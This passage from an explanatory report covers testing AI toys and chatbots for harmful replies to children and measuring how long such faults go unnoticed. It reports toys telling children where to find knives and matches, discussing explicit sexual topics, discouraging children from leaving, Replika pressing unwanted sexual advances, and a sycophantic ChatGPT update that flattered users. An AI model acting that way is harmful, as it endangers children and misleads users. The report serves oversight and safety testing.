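3. **Write the scripts in advance, by type of harm.** PIRG's researchers asked about guns, knives, matches, pills and plastic bags, and separately about sex, drugs and violence. The company's own promises are another source of questions. Curio's app tells parents that its toys avoid adult themes, violence and politics, so the company can hardly dispute a test of those subjects.
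4. **Run short and long sessions.** PIRG's long ones lasted from ten minutes to an hour. Testers should check that the product remembers what they said. Miko 3 usually didn't: a researcher told it his favourite colour and then asked what it was, and the robot didn't know. An hour with such a toy is really a series of very short conversations.
5. **Repeat every script in a fresh session**, because the replies vary.
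6. **Record everything, including the tester's side.** Video is best for a toy with a face. When a researcher asked Miko 3 "Can I go now?", the robot looked scared, put its hands to its face and rocked back and forth, none of which would appear in a transcript.
7. **Note the date, the settings and every version number the product shows.** Kumma's owners can choose between language models on a website. The bear said where to find knives while running its default model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, but gave its most detailed instructions for lighting a match while running a model from Mistral, a French company. A tester who repeated the match question on the default setting could get a different answer and wrongly conclude that FoloToy had fixed the fault.
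8. **Have two people score the transcripts separately**, using written rules and, if possible, without knowing which product they are reading. The rules need to cover mixed replies. Kumma suggested looking for knives in a kitchen drawer or a knife block, and in the same reply advised asking an adult for help. One scorer might pass that reply for the advice and another fail it for the directions.

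Testers tend to run each script too few times because repetition is tedious. The table shows the chance of seeing at least one harmful reply to a script, assuming each try is independent.

| Share of tries that produce a harmful reply | 1 try | 5 tries | 10 tries | 20 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 50% | 97% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 1 in 5 | 20% | 67% | 89% | 99% |
| 1 in 20 | 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% |

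A tester who asks each question once will miss most faults that appear one time in five. Even after 20 harmless replies to the same script, the true failure rate for that script could be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

A thorough test is still cheap. Suppose a tester writes five short scripts for each of six types of harm and runs each script ten times. At two minutes a run, that takes ten hours. Running one hour-long conversation five times for each type of harm takes another 30. If two scorers each spend 20 hours reading the transcripts, the total is 80 hours, or $1,600 at the $20 an hour assumed earlier for reviewers. For a toy, the short scripts could be played overnight from a laptop with a loudspeaker.

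Adult testers can't easily reproduce how children talk to a toy. Speech recognition generally makes more mistakes with small children's voices, and four-year-olds mumble, change the subject and talk to pets. Having a child ask a toy about sex or self-harm would be wrong, so testers have to accept the difference or reduce it by using a computer-generated child's voice.

### What testers have found in AI toys

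#### PIRG's 2025 round

Murray and colleagues could fully test three toys: Curio's plush rocket Grok (no relation to xAI's model), the Miko 3 robot and the Kumma bear. They set the user's age to five on Grok and Miko 3, but Kumma had no age setting. *Knives, kinks, and shooters*, an account of the test by the security company Kaspersky, omits this exception and says the researchers set the age to five for all the toys.

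| Toy | Dangerous objects it helped to find | Mature subjects in short chats | Mature subjects in long chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | plastic bags | often said it wasn't sure and changed the subject | kept to its limits |
| Miko 3 | plastic bags, matches | usually referred the user to a grown-up | couldn't hold a long chat |
| Kumma | knives, pills, matches, plastic bags | gave some information, then changed the subject | discussed a wide range of explicit sexual subjects |

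Kumma's failures in long conversations attracted the most attention. In one conversation, a researcher talked about the cartoon *Peppa Pig* and innocent things to do on a date, and then mentioned "kink". The bear explained the idea, listed several kinds when prompted, and asked which sounded most fun. In other sessions, some an hour long, it described sexual positions and brought up role-play between teachers and students without any suggestion from the researcher.

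The researchers also looked at how the toys tried to keep a user's attention, and the toys ranked differently on this. Miko 3 gave out "gems" for daily use and sometimes discouraged the user from leaving. When a researcher said "I want to play with my friends", it began to play a nursery rhyme video. Grok sometimes replied to a goodbye with "Oh, no. Bummer" and proposed another game. Kumma, which was much the worst of the three on sexual content, mostly just asked follow-up questions and let users leave. A single overall score would hide these differences, so a buyer needs the results for each type of harm.

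All three toys also answered questions about religion. Miko 3 described the Bible as a mix of history and imagination. Some parents would be happy with that answer and others appalled, so no scoring rule can satisfy both. Testers can report such replies separately from those that nearly everyone would call harmful.

#### PIRG's 2026 round

PIRG tested seven toys the following year. According to Daily Voice, two of them gave sexually explicit answers and also told researchers where to find dangerous items, and their filters became less reliable as the conversations went on. One of the two, a $120 stuffed animal called the GoLabs AI Panda, gave a ten-point list of places in the house to look for knives and began its instructions for lighting a match with a remark about avoiding burns. Some of the other toys did better.

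The researchers found other faults just by having the toys in the room, and a test made up only of scripted questions could have missed them. Curio's Grok and a robotic pet called the Ropet Kamomo listened to nearby conversations whenever they were on. The Ropet also took photos of a researcher who hadn't expected it, even in a "Minor Mode" that its maker says prevents new photos.

The seven toys PIRG tested are a small part of the market. A coalition of child safety groups counted more than 50 AI toys on Amazon's US site in November 2026. Many were promoted for children as young as three, in listings that also gave an age of 16 to 18. Even if PIRG had picked its seven at random from all the AI toys on sale, two failures would be consistent with anywhere from 4% to 71% of them having the same faults.

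#### NBC News and the Contixo cat

The American broadcaster NBC News published its own tests in November 2026. The worst results came from the Contixo AI Pixie-Paw, a plush cat that the company advertised for "storytelling, learning & safe roleplay" from age three. Tangermann (2026) reports in *AI-Powered “Safe Roleplay” Plushie for Kids Pulled From Shelves After It’s Caught* that the cat described mass killings and rape in the genocide of the Rohingya in Myanmar, gave a graphic account of Soviet soldiers massacring Polish prisoners in the Second World War, and defined gang rape.

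Tangermann doesn't report what the testers asked or how many times they asked it. They probably named the Rohingya themselves, since a plush cat is unlikely to mention them unprompted. The quoted answers would be acceptable in an encyclopedia, and their main fault is that they are unsuitable for a young child. The automated monitors described earlier would need a rule about what a three-year-old should hear, because a classifier for threats, pornography or encouragement of violence may not flag accurate history.

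Other toys in NBC's tests switched from English to Mandarin without warning or had trouble spelling "apple". These faults are minor by comparison, but a child could easily run into them during normal play.

#### Common Sense Media's 27%

Common Sense Media assessed three toys in January 2026: Miko 3, Bondu and Curio's plush toy Grem. It rated the overall risk of AI toys "unacceptable". All three had guardrails around sensitive subjects, but Common Sense Media judged 27% of outputs unsuitable for children. These included content about self-harm and drugs, risky advice and unsafe role-play. Many replies were also too complicated for a young child to follow. Education Week's *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (2026) adds that such toys may tell children they love them and ask about their daily lives.

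The most widely quoted number about AI toys, 27%, is easy to misuse. It combines three products and several very different problems, so it can't be used to tell which toy was worst or how many replies were dangerous rather than merely unsuitable. The margin of error also depends on the number of outputs, and would be about nine percentage points either way with 100 outputs and about three with 1,000. Most importantly, the testers deliberately asked about sensitive subjects, and another team asking gentler questions could have reported 5%.

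Smaller tests have had similar results. WSB-TV, an Atlanta television station, found that some toys for children as young as three talked about risky subjects while saying that a trusted adult might explain them better. Kumma did the same when discussing knives. Several independent testers have now seen toys recommend an adult and then answer anyway, which suggests that the fault is common in such toys.

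### Tests of a companion app and of voice assistants

Two American campaign groups, Heat Initiative and ParentsTogether Action (2025), tested Character.AI for *Darling Please Come Back Soon*, before the company ended open-ended chat for users under 18. Adult researchers used accounts registered to children and spent 50 hours talking to 50 of the app's characters. They logged 669 harmful interactions, an average of one every four and a half minutes:

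| Type of harm | Interactions |
|---|---|
| Grooming and sexual exploitation | 296 |
| Emotional manipulation and addiction | 173 |
| Violence and harm to self or others | 98 |
| Mental health risks | 58 |
| Racism and hate speech | 44 |

A rate per hour is easier to relate to a child's life than a share of outputs, because parents know roughly how long their child spends in an app. The rate still depends on which characters the researchers picked and how they replied to them. A teenager who spends an evening with a homework helper won't see a harmful message every four and a half minutes, while one who seeks out a violent boyfriend character might see them more often.

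One of the best-designed tests of voice assistants is now old. In *Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants for Medical Information* (2018), Bickmore and colleagues gave 54 people medical problems to put to Siri, Alexa or Google Assistant. Participants asked in their own words, as many times as they liked, then reported what they would do. They reached an answer in only 168 of 394 attempts. In 49 of those 168 (29%), the action they chose could have harmed a patient, and in 27 (16%) it could have caused a death.

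These assistants relied on web searches and prepared answers, so the percentages don't describe today's generative versions. The method is still worth copying. Nobody was trying to make the assistant fail, and the researchers judged both what the assistant said and what the listener would do next. Two people scoring a transcript may not notice when an accurate reply leaves a user with the wrong idea, perhaps because the user left out an important fact and the assistant never asked for it.

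### Did the testers push the products into failure?

A company whose toy has failed in public can object that no child talks like the testers. In one test, an adult spent an hour steering the conversation towards sex, and the teddy bear eventually discussed it. OpenAI has made a similar argument about an actual user, Adam Raine, saying he got around its safeguards. Murray and colleagues partly agree, since they think a child would be unlikely to ask about sexual role-play the way their researcher did. They also mention a *New York Times* article in which another Curio toy said where to find bleach, knives, matches and guns, but only after more aggressive prompting that a young child might not manage.

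The objection is much stronger for some findings than for others, depending on what the tester did just before the bad reply.

| What the tester did | Example | Who might get the same reply |
|---|---|---|
| Made an ordinary remark | Miko 3 started a video when the user wanted to play with friends | any child |
| Asked a plain question about something dangerous | Kumma said where knives are usually kept | a curious child |
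| Asked leading questions | Kumma listed kinds of kink | an older child, or one repeating a word heard elsewhere |
| Left the subject alone until the toy raised it | Kumma brought up teacher-student role-play | a child whose conversation has already gone wrong |

The objection that testers are attacking a toy's guardrails fails for ordinary remarks, such as "goodbye" or "Hey Miko", which the robot sometimes took for the name of a shooting game. It is almost as weak for plain questions about knives or matches, since small children often ask where things are and how they work.

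The objection is strongest against findings that followed leading questions. But the toys PIRG tested were for a wide range of ages. Curio markets Grok, a plush rocket, for children from 3 to 12, and many 12-year-olds would try to make it say something rude to impress a friend. A company that sells to that age group should expect leading questions.

Subjects that the toy raises itself are the hardest to judge. Kumma repeatedly introduced sexual ideas that the tester had never mentioned, so the tester can't have led it to them. But the tester had already turned the conversation to sex. The transcripts show that Kumma would escalate a sexual conversation, but they provide no evidence that it would start one with a child who was talking about dinosaurs. To find that out, a tester would have to hold many long, innocent conversations. Testers publish few of these, perhaps because they attract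 little press coverage.

Comparing toys also helps to answer the objection. If every toy failed after an hour with a determined adult, the test would reveal little about any one of them, but Grok kept to its limits in PIRG's long sessions. In a game about Norse warriors, it readily discussed the glory of dying in battle, but when a researcher asked about weapons, it suggested sticking to make-believe. So the technology available in 2025 allowed a toy maker to do better than FoloToy did.

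Safety rules for ordinary toys settled long ago how roughly testers should treat them. Under American test methods, laboratories simulate both use and abuse by dropping a toy, twisting its parts and pulling at them with a set force to see whether anything small comes off. Because the force is known in advance, manufacturers can't object that a real toddler would have pulled less hard. AI toys have no agreed equivalent. Testers could create one by grading their scripts, from an ordinary remark to an hour of leading questions, and reporting the failure rate at each grade. A toy that fails at the lowest grade is unfit for sale, but failure only at the highest grade might be tolerable in a toy for ten-year-olds whose parents get the transcripts.

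Testers should also publish whole conversations. PIRG printed long extracts from its conversations with Kumma, so readers can see who introduced each idea. Tangermann's account leaves out NBC's questions to the Contixo cat, so its readers can't place the cat's replies in the table.

### Why a test can't show how often children meet a fault

A single recorded reply proves that a product can say something. Estimating how often children hear it takes two numbers:

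share of conversations with the harmful reply = share in which a child asks the question × share of times the product answers it harmfully

Outside testers can repeat a script to measure how often a product responds harmfully to a given request, but they know almost nothing about how often users make that request. Suppose a toy explains how to light a match one time in five when asked, and it holds 200,000 conversations a day. If a child asks about matches in one conversation in 1,000, the toy gives the instructions 40 times a day. If a child asks in only one in 100,000, the toy gives them once every two and a half days, although the test result is the same.

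The formula assumes one question and one kind of reply. With leading questions, the failure rate also depends on everything said earlier in the conversation. Nobody can therefore use Kumma's hour-long transcripts, or the finding that 27% of outputs were unsuitable, to calculate how many children would be affected.

Tests can also underestimate problems. A fault that affects one innocent conversation in 5,000 would reach 40 children a day at that toy's volume, but a tester who held 300 innocent conversations would have only a 6% chance of seeing it. Some faults also take weeks to develop, as when a companion app's character slowly becomes possessive, and few testers can pretend to be its friend for that long. So outside tests probably overstate how often a teddy bear talks to children about sex, and miss many rarer or slower problems.

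After a test by PIRG or NBC, the toy's operator can search the last 30 days of transcripts for the same questions and count how many children asked them and what the toy replied. An overseer who receives a worrying test result should request that count immediately, before the operator deletes the records. If the operator keeps no records, or can't read them, the best substitute is transcripts of ordinary play from volunteer families.

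This limit also affects what a test can do for a regulator or a shop. In November 2026, more than 155 child safety groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to suspend sales of AI toys until independent tests showed them to be safe. A test can show that a toy passed 300 published scripts at a stated grade of pressure, on a specific version of its software, but no affordable test can show that the toy will never say anything harmful. A shop could still require every toy it sells to pass such a test, and the GoLabs panda would probably fail.

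### Parents, reviews and forums

Parents and users see how the product behaves in ordinary life, which testers can't. They come across faults without looking for them, so nobody can accuse them of steering the conversation toward a fault.

Parents who have transcripts are best placed to test an AI toy from outside. In *Unsafe Toys*, Weisbaum passes on PIRG's advice to check before buying whether a toy shares transcripts, alerts parents to worrying subjects and lets them turn it off remotely. Parents can also run a short test before the child gets the toy. In ten minutes, they can ask it where the knives are, ask how to light a match, say it's time to leave, and then compare the app's transcript with what the toy said. If the transcript is incomplete, they will know not to rely on it.

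A parent who reads one conversation a day for a month and finds nothing wrong can conclude, by the rule of three, only that fewer than one conversation in ten is harmful. If 5,000 parents did the same and somebody pooled their answers, the sample would be 150,000 conversations, enough to test for serious harm at a rate of 1 in 50,000. The operator could organise this with a monthly question in its app, and so could a consumer group. However, parents skim, and those who volunteer may have unusually well-supervised children.

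#### Harm in app-store reviews

Users of companion apps leave a lot of public evidence. Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025), in *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, collected 35,105 negative reviews of Replika from Google's app store and found 800 that described sexual harassment by the chatbot, including uninvited advances and advances that continued after the user told it to stop. In 22% of these cases the chatbot persistently ignored limits the user had set, 13% involved unwanted requests to exchange photos, and in 11% the user felt that the app was using sexual messages to sell a paid subscription. Some users had wanted only a friend or emotional support.

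The product brought up sex unprompted with real users who were not testing it. A scripted test that began with a sexual question could not have shown this. The complaints about subscriptions also suggest a possible cause in the operator's business, which someone judging the company's oversight would want to investigate.

The 800 reviews are 2.3% of the negative ones, but complaints can't show how many users Replika harassed. The researchers also usually couldn't check the accounts, because reviews rarely include the conversation. But 800 people are unlikely to have invented the same behaviour independently, so the study is strong evidence that the fault existed and affected more than a handful of users.

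Forums offer more detail because users often post screenshots. Ren and colleagues got the Replika excerpts for their test of automated judges this way. A screenshot shows the product's exact words, but the poster may have cropped out what led to them, or forged the image, which takes about a minute. A tester can check a post by entering the same messages 20 times on a new account and seeing whether the product responds the same way.

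Reviews are much less useful for AI toys, because parents write them and seldom hear the conversations.

Anyone responsible for a product can search its reviews and forums in an hour or two a month. It makes sense to read the one-star and two-star reviews in full if there are only a few hundred, and otherwise to search them for words such as "inappropriate", "creepy", "scared" and "my daughter". The dates matter too, because three similar complaints in the week after an update are a better reason to start testing than 30 spread over several years.

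## How long harmful outputs go unnoticed

Tests and complaints can prove that a product has a fault, but they rarely show how long users had been exposed to it. This period, called the fault's detection latency, runs from the first harmful output of a given kind until someone who can act on it finds out, such as an engineer who can change the product's instructions. Until then, the product can give the same harmful reply to any number of users.

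### The stages of delay

Between the first harmful output and a fix there are four stages. Detection latency is the sum of the first three.

1. From the first harmful output to the first record. An operator that logs conversations has a record within seconds. If it keeps nothing, the first record may be a tester's video, made months later.
2. From the record to a flag. A monitor can flag a reply almost at once. Without one, the record sits in the log until a reviewer happens to pick it or a user complains.
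3. From the flag to a human. Somebody has to open the conversation, which OpenAI aims to do within an hour for its Trusted Contact feature.
4. From the human to a fix. The operator has to confirm the fault, decide what to do and change the product.

In the log entry shown earlier, the conversation about candles began at 18:42 and lasted 26 minutes. The toy explained how to strike a match in the 31st of its 44 replies, so it must have done so at about 19:00. The log recorded the reply immediately, and the monitor flagged it, but a reviewer didn't open the transcript until 09:10 the next morning. Nearly all of the 14-hour delay was the overnight wait for a reviewer, so an evening shift would have removed most of it, and a better monitor would have made almost no difference.

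Those 14 hours apply to one conversation. If the toy had given another child the same instructions a week earlier and the monitor had missed that conversation, the fault would have gone undetected for more than a week.

| Kind of oversight | Stage it shortens | What can still cause a delay |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | first output to record | nobody reads the log |
| Automated monitor | record to flag | flags wait for a reader |
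| Random review | record to flag and flag to human, in one step | rare harms seldom turn up in the sample |
| A night shift | flag to human | the monitor has to flag the conversation first |
| A button for reporting a reply | record to flag | the user has to recognise the fault |
| Outside tests | first output to record, if the operator keeps none | testers try few products, often once a year |
| A named person who can withdraw the product | human to fix | that person has to hear about the fault |

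An operator should therefore measure how long each stage takes before spending money on any of them. The Raine family's lawsuit alleges an extreme case in which a user's messages were flagged hundreds of times and no one at OpenAI stepped in.

### Five documented cases

| Product | When the fault could have begun | Who noticed | When | First response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexa | about a year earlier, when the "penny challenge" spread online | a mother, from a reply to her daughter | 26 December 2021 | Amazon changed Alexa within two days |
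| ChatGPT | 24 April 2025 | users, and staff watching early use | by 27 April 2025 | OpenAI changed its instructions that night |
| Kumma bear | May 2024 at the earliest, on its default model | PIRG's researchers, first in an online demo | report of 13 November 2025 | OpenAI cut off the toy maker, which paused sales within days |
| Alilo bunny | unknown | PIRG's researchers | December 2025 | the company promised a review |
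| Contixo cat | unknown | NBC News reporters | November 2026 | three retailers agreed to stop selling it |

OpenAI is the only one of the five companies known to have played a part in finding its own fault.

#### Alexa and the coin

In December 2021 a ten-year-old girl asked Alexa for a challenge on her family's Echo speaker. Alexa told her to plug a phone charger halfway into a wall outlet and touch a penny to the exposed prongs. It introduced the idea as "something I found on the web" and named the website, according to Tom's Guide's *Alexa tells 10-year-old to touch penny to outlet*. The article on that website had warned readers about such challenges, as SiliconANGLE's *Amazon releases update after Alexa issues dangerous ‘challenge’ to child* (2021) explains, but Alexa read out the instructions without the warning.

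The girl's mother, Kristin Livdahl, posted a screenshot of the reply on Twitter on 26 December. The BBC and others reported it on 28 December, and by then Amazon had updated Alexa. Amazon said it had corrected the error as soon as it learned of it, according to Republic World's *Amazon fixes issue after Alexa 'challenges' 10-year-old to put coin in plug*.

Amazon fixed the fault quickly after learning of it, but that doesn't show how long the fault had gone unnoticed. Republic World dates the spread of the challenge on TikTok and other sites to about a year earlier, so Alexa could have been giving this answer for months. To find out, Amazon would have had to search its records for other people who asked for a challenge and got the same reply. Amazon learned of the fault only because an adult found out what Alexa had said, understood the danger and had a screenshot to prove it.

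#### The over-agreeable ChatGPT

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and by Friday every user had it. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Users complained about its tone, as The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports. OpenAI spent two days watching user feedback and internal signals, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the model's instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

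The first fix came about three days after the first user got the update, and the full fix came after about five. OpenAI had tested the update in four ways before releasing it, and has explained how the fault got through.

| Check before release | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests on prepared questions | generally good, but none of the tests required for release tracked sycophancy |
| Safety tests | focused mostly on harm that a malicious user might try to cause |
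| A trial with a small number of users | the users seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on testing by experienced staff | some testers said that the model "felt" slightly off |

OpenAI released the update because its measurements looked good and the testers had only an impression that something was wrong. It later called this decision "the wrong call". Some of its staff had noticed a symptom of the problem before the update reached ordinary users, though nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy in particular. The company lost time because it had no rule for cases where a tester's judgement conflicts with good measurements. It has since said that it will block releases over behaviour or personality problems even when other measurements look good, and that it is adding tests for sycophancy.

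User ratings were a poor way to detect this fault. OpenAI had begun using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train the update, and it believes they probably made the model more agreeable, because people tend to like agreement. A company that judges a new version by how much users enjoy it can easily approve one that flatters them. This mistake is especially likely with companion apps, because their users come for affection.

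Three days may also be an underestimate. OpenAI writes that it had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while" before April. If earlier versions had a milder form of the fault, users had been exposed to it for longer.

#### The three toys

Kumma's fault was easy to find. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Steps In After FoloToy's AI Teddy Bear Talks Inappropriate Sexual Topics* reports that PIRG's researchers saw the first signs in an online demo provided by FoloToy. When they asked where to find matches, the demo suggested dating apps. RJ Cross of PIRG told Walker, in *FoloToy AI toy bear ‘Kumma’ speaks of sex, knives and pills*, that the researchers had used very basic prompts. Anyone at FoloToy could have typed the same question into the demo. OpenAI says that it monitors developers, but it suspended the company only after PIRG had published its results. FoloToy's *Building AI Toys for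 Families* also starts its account of the sales pause with concerns that came up the month before. The pause lasted about a week, according to Engadget's *FoloToy's AI teddy bear is back on sale*.

The longest measurable delay in the case of the Alilo bunny came after the fault was discovered. In December 2025, PIRG reported that the toy would define "kink" and bring up new sexual ideas unprompted, according to Futurism. A spokesperson told NBC News that month that Alilo was conducting a "rigorous and detailed review". PIRG tested the bunny again for its November 2026 report and got sexually explicit answers for the second year running, along with directions to bleach, batteries and knives, according to Daily Voice. *Major retailers pull AI toys for children amid concerns* (Wingfield, 2026) reports that Amazon, Walmart and Macy's had stopped selling new AI toys for children by 3 December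 2026, and gives the Alilo bunny as an example of such toys. About a year therefore passed between the public warning and the retailers' action, and nobody needed better monitoring to know about the fault during that time.

The last stage can end at different times in different shops, as it did for the Contixo cat. Walmart, Target and Macy's agreed to remove it from their online stores after NBC News contacted them. Amazon, which had sold NBC its cat, did not respond and was still offering the toy on 17 November, according to Tangermann. A little over two weeks later, Ulanoff (2026) reported in *Amazon is pulling many AI toys from its store* that Amazon was removing many such toys and introducing stricter checks.

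### When nobody knows when the fault began

Only the ChatGPT case has a reliable start date. For the others, the best substitute is the toy's time on sale. A toy can't harm a customer before its first sale, so this is an upper limit on the latency. The true latency is usually shorter. An update may have introduced the fault long after the toy went on sale, or months may have passed before a child asked a question that triggered it. Testers obtained the only harmful replies on record from Kumma, so they may have found the fault before any child heard a harmful reply.

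The history of a product's software can limit how long a fault went unnoticed more tightly than its sale date. OpenAI put GPT-4o into ChatGPT in May 2024. Kumma used that model by default when Murray and colleagues tested it, so its sexually explicit conversations on that model were at most 18 months old when PIRG published them in November 2025. The Alilo bunny was supposed to run on GPT-4o mini, a smaller version that OpenAI released in July 2024. If it did, the limit for its fault is about 17 months. For Alexa, the time on sale is almost useless as an estimate, because Amazon had sold Echo speakers since 2014 but Alexa couldn't have read out an article about the penny challenge until one had been written.

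The time on sale can also understate the delay. A toy that appeared on Amazon in June may have been sold in its maker's own shop since January, or the maker may have used the same software in an older product. A limit based on GPT-4o could also be too low, because Kumma could have behaved just as badly on an earlier model.

PIRG's researchers knew about Kumma's harmful outputs before 13 November 2025, but they couldn't fix the toy, so the latency ended only when FoloToy or OpenAI found out. Testers who hold back a serious finding until their report launches extend the latency. They can avoid this by telling the company at once and publishing later.

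### Faults that nobody finds

Documented cases are a biased sample of faults because they exclude faults that nobody has found. Suppose ten faults begin on 1 January 2025. The operator finds five after an average of 20 days, and the other five are still undetected at the end of 2026. The average detection time for the known cases is 20 days, but including the undetected faults, at 730 days each so far, raises the average to at least 375 days.

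Improving oversight can therefore make the published average worse. If the operator in this example hires a good tester who finds one of the old faults on the last day of 2026, the average for known cases rises from 20 days to 138. If an operator's average never rises, the operator may have stopped looking for old faults.

Recent cases are biased towards short delays, because a fault that began in October 2026 can be in a list drawn up that December only if somebody found it within two months. The cases that reach the news also tend to be shocking and easy to quote, so a teddy bear that talks about bondage is more likely to be reported than one that slowly discourages a child from playing with friends.

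The timing of outside tests also affects what the public hears about toys. PIRG published its results in November of both years, with a follow-up in December 2025, and NBC News published in December 2025 and November 2026. Publishing in those months helps warn people who are about to buy presents, but a fault that appears in January may go untested for ten months.

Even that assumes that someone tests the toy. If only 50 AI toys were on sale, and PIRG tested seven at random every November and never missed a fault, each toy would have a 14% chance of being tested each year. A fault that began on a random date would go unnoticed for more than six and a half years on average. Other testers shorten this time, and PIRG probably chooses popular toys, but the maker of an obscure toy can't count on a consumer group to find its mistakes.

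### The expected wait

An operator can estimate its detection latency in advance. If harmful conversations occur h times a day, and the operator's checks catch a share s of them, it catches h × s a day on average. The average wait for the first catch is then:

mean wait in days = 1 ÷ (h × s)

If harmful conversations occur independently and at a steady rate, the chance of having caught none after t days is e^(−h × s × t). Integrating that chance over all values of t gives a mean time to the first catch of 1 ÷ (h × s) days.

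In the hypothetical product, four of the 200,000 daily conversations are seriously harmful, and reviewers can read 500 a day. If they choose at random, s is 500 ÷ 200,000, or 0.25%. If they read flags instead, they have time for half of the 1,000 that the monitor raises each day. The monitor flags 70% of the harmful conversations, so s is half of 70%, or 35%. The last row of the table covers the 1.2 harmful conversations a day that the monitor misses, which reviewers can find only by reading at random.

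| What reviewers read | Harmful conversations caught a day | Mean wait | One wait in 20 is longer than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 random conversations | 4 × 0.25% = 0.01 | 100 days | 300 days |
| 500 flags | 4 × 35% = 1.4 | 17 hours | 51 hours |
| 500 random conversations, for harms the monitor misses | 1.2 × 0.25% = 0.003 | 333 days | 1,000 days |

The time random review takes to find a harmful output varies a great deal. Half of the waits are shorter than about 70% of the mean, while a few last three times the mean. An operator that relies on random review and has found nothing in 200 days may have missed harmful outputs by chance.

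The number of people affected before the first catch depends only on s, not on how common the harm is. On average, the product has 1 ÷ s harmful conversations up to and including the first one the operator catches, which is 400 with random review and about three with flags. On a smaller product with 2,000 conversations a day and the same rate of harm, reviewers who read 500 at random would still wait 100 days on average for the first catch, but only about four harmful conversations would take place in that time.

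The 17 hours are the wait for the first serious harm of any kind, whereas detection latency is the wait for one particular kind. Suppose a toy explains how to light a fire in one of the four harmful conversations each day. If the monitor catches 70% of these, the mean wait is nearly three days. If it has no category for fire and flags none of them, reviewers have to find one at random, which takes 400 days on average. A monitor with good overall recall can therefore leave some faults undetected for more than a year.

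The split of 500 transcripts suggested earlier included 150 near misses and 200 random conversations a day. Near misses are conversations that score between 0.50 and 0.80. Of the roughly 9,000 a day in that range, about 0.8 are seriously harmful, so reviewers reading 150 a day would take an average of 75 days to find one. Another 0.4 seriously harmful conversations a day score below 0.50, and the random sample would take 2,500 days, or nearly seven years, to find one. Internal review is close to useless for these lower-scoring harms, so the operator has to rely on complaints and deliberate testing.

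Complaints can reveal harmful replies faster than random review. If one in 100 users who hear a seriously harmful reply reports it, and somebody reads the reports, s is 1% and the mean wait is 25 days, a quarter of the wait under random review. A visible report button may be the cheapest way to shorten the delay for a companion app used by adults, but it helps much less with a small child's toy.

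#### What the assumptions leave out

The formula assumes that reviewers recognise every harmful conversation they read. If they recognise only 80%, each wait is a quarter longer, so 100 days become 125 and 17 hours become 21. The formula also assumes that they read each conversation as soon as it ends. Any time in a queue is extra, and so is the time needed for a fix.

Harmful conversations also tend to come in clusters, which can make them easier or harder to detect. Suppose a faulty update causes all 120 of a month's seriously harmful conversations in a single day, and the operator then happens to replace it. Reviewers reading flagged conversations would see about 39 of them that day, the first probably within an hour or so. Reviewers reading a random sample would have only a 26% chance of seeing even one. If they missed them all, they would probably never learn about the fault, and the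 transcripts would be gone in 30 days.

When harmful outputs cluster in a known place, such as very long sessions, reviewers can find them sooner by concentrating there. But if the cluster is a kind of harm that the monitor doesn't recognise, the monitor misses every conversation in it, and reviewers can't tell this from the average recall.

The formula fits the ChatGPT case poorly. The update affected a huge number of conversations, so under the formula someone should have caught a sycophantic reply within minutes. People probably did read such replies that quickly, but a single flattering answer looks like ordinary friendliness, and OpenAI needed two days of feedback to be sure that the model had changed. When a mild fault appears in every conversation, the delay depends on how quickly the operator notices a pattern. Comparing the new and old versions on the same questions is a faster way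 to find one than reading more transcripts.

### Measuring the delay

Systematic figures on how long these faults last are hard to find. Incident databases mostly record what happened and whom it affected. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that collects news reports of AI incidents. Its entry on the exposed Bondu transcripts, *AI Toy Company Exposes 50,000 Children's Chat Logs Due to Security Flaw*, lists the industry, the people affected, the type of harm and the AI system's task, but has no field for when the problem began or when somebody discovered it.

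The start date for harmful outputs would sometimes be hard to define. OECD's *AI Toys for Children Found to Cause Harmful and Inappropriate Interactions* (2026) covers Common Sense Media's findings on Miko 3, Grem and Bondu. Its AI-generated summary refers to direct harm to children, but Common Sense Media's own testers had prompted the replies it rated. A database would have to record separately when a tester first got a bad reply and when a child first did, and the second date would often be blank.

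Of the companies in the five cases, OpenAI has published the most complete timeline, with the date of each step from release to rollback. It covers only one fault, which the company had already had to explain in public.

Operators can date their own faults much more easily than outsiders can. Once they know of a fault, they can search the log for earlier examples. An operator that deletes transcripts after 30 days can't look back any further, so if it finds an example on the oldest day in the log, it should record the latency as "at least 30 days". It can then replay the conversation on older versions of the model and the instructions, if the provider still offers them, to see which version introduced the fault. The release date of that version is the earliest the fault could have started, as it is for Kumma. Old complaints and app-store reviews may show that the fault started before the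 oldest example in the log.

To measure the later stages, an operator can run a monthly drill in which it adds a few invented harmful conversations to the log before the monitor processes it, then records how long each takes to reach a person with the power to act. Some should arrive late on a Saturday, and some should involve harms that the monitor has no category for. Suppose that 35 of 50 such conversations reach someone within 30 days, with a median time of 14 hours, and the other 15 never do. The operator should report all three figures, because an average over the 35 alone would repeat the mistake of counting only the faults that somebody found.

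An overseer who can't run a drill can ask the operator about its last three serious faults. For each one, the operator should be able to say when the earliest known harmful output occurred, when the first flag or complaint came in, when someone able to act learned of it, and when it was fixed. It should also say who noticed first. If a journalist or a parent noticed first all three times, the operator's own checks are probably not finding much.

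## Getting a fault fixed and checking that it stays fixed

Once someone who can change the product knows about a fault, stopping it may take only minutes. An AI toy's replies, for example, usually come from a server, so one change there reaches every toy already sold, without a recall. But a later model update or a new line in the operator's instructions can bring the fault back.

### Reproducing the fault and limiting the harm

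In the log entry shown earlier, a toy explained to a six-year-old how to strike a match. Suppose children ask this toy about matches in 200 conversations a day, and it gives the instructions in 40 of them.

An engineer first has to reproduce the fault. The log holds the full input for the 31st reply, so the engineer can send it to the same model version, with the same instructions, 100 times. If 20 of the replies explain how to strike a match, the failure rate for that input is about 20%, and the engineer can judge any repair against that rate. If the engineer had run the input only once, the reply would probably have been harmless and the complaint would have been closed.

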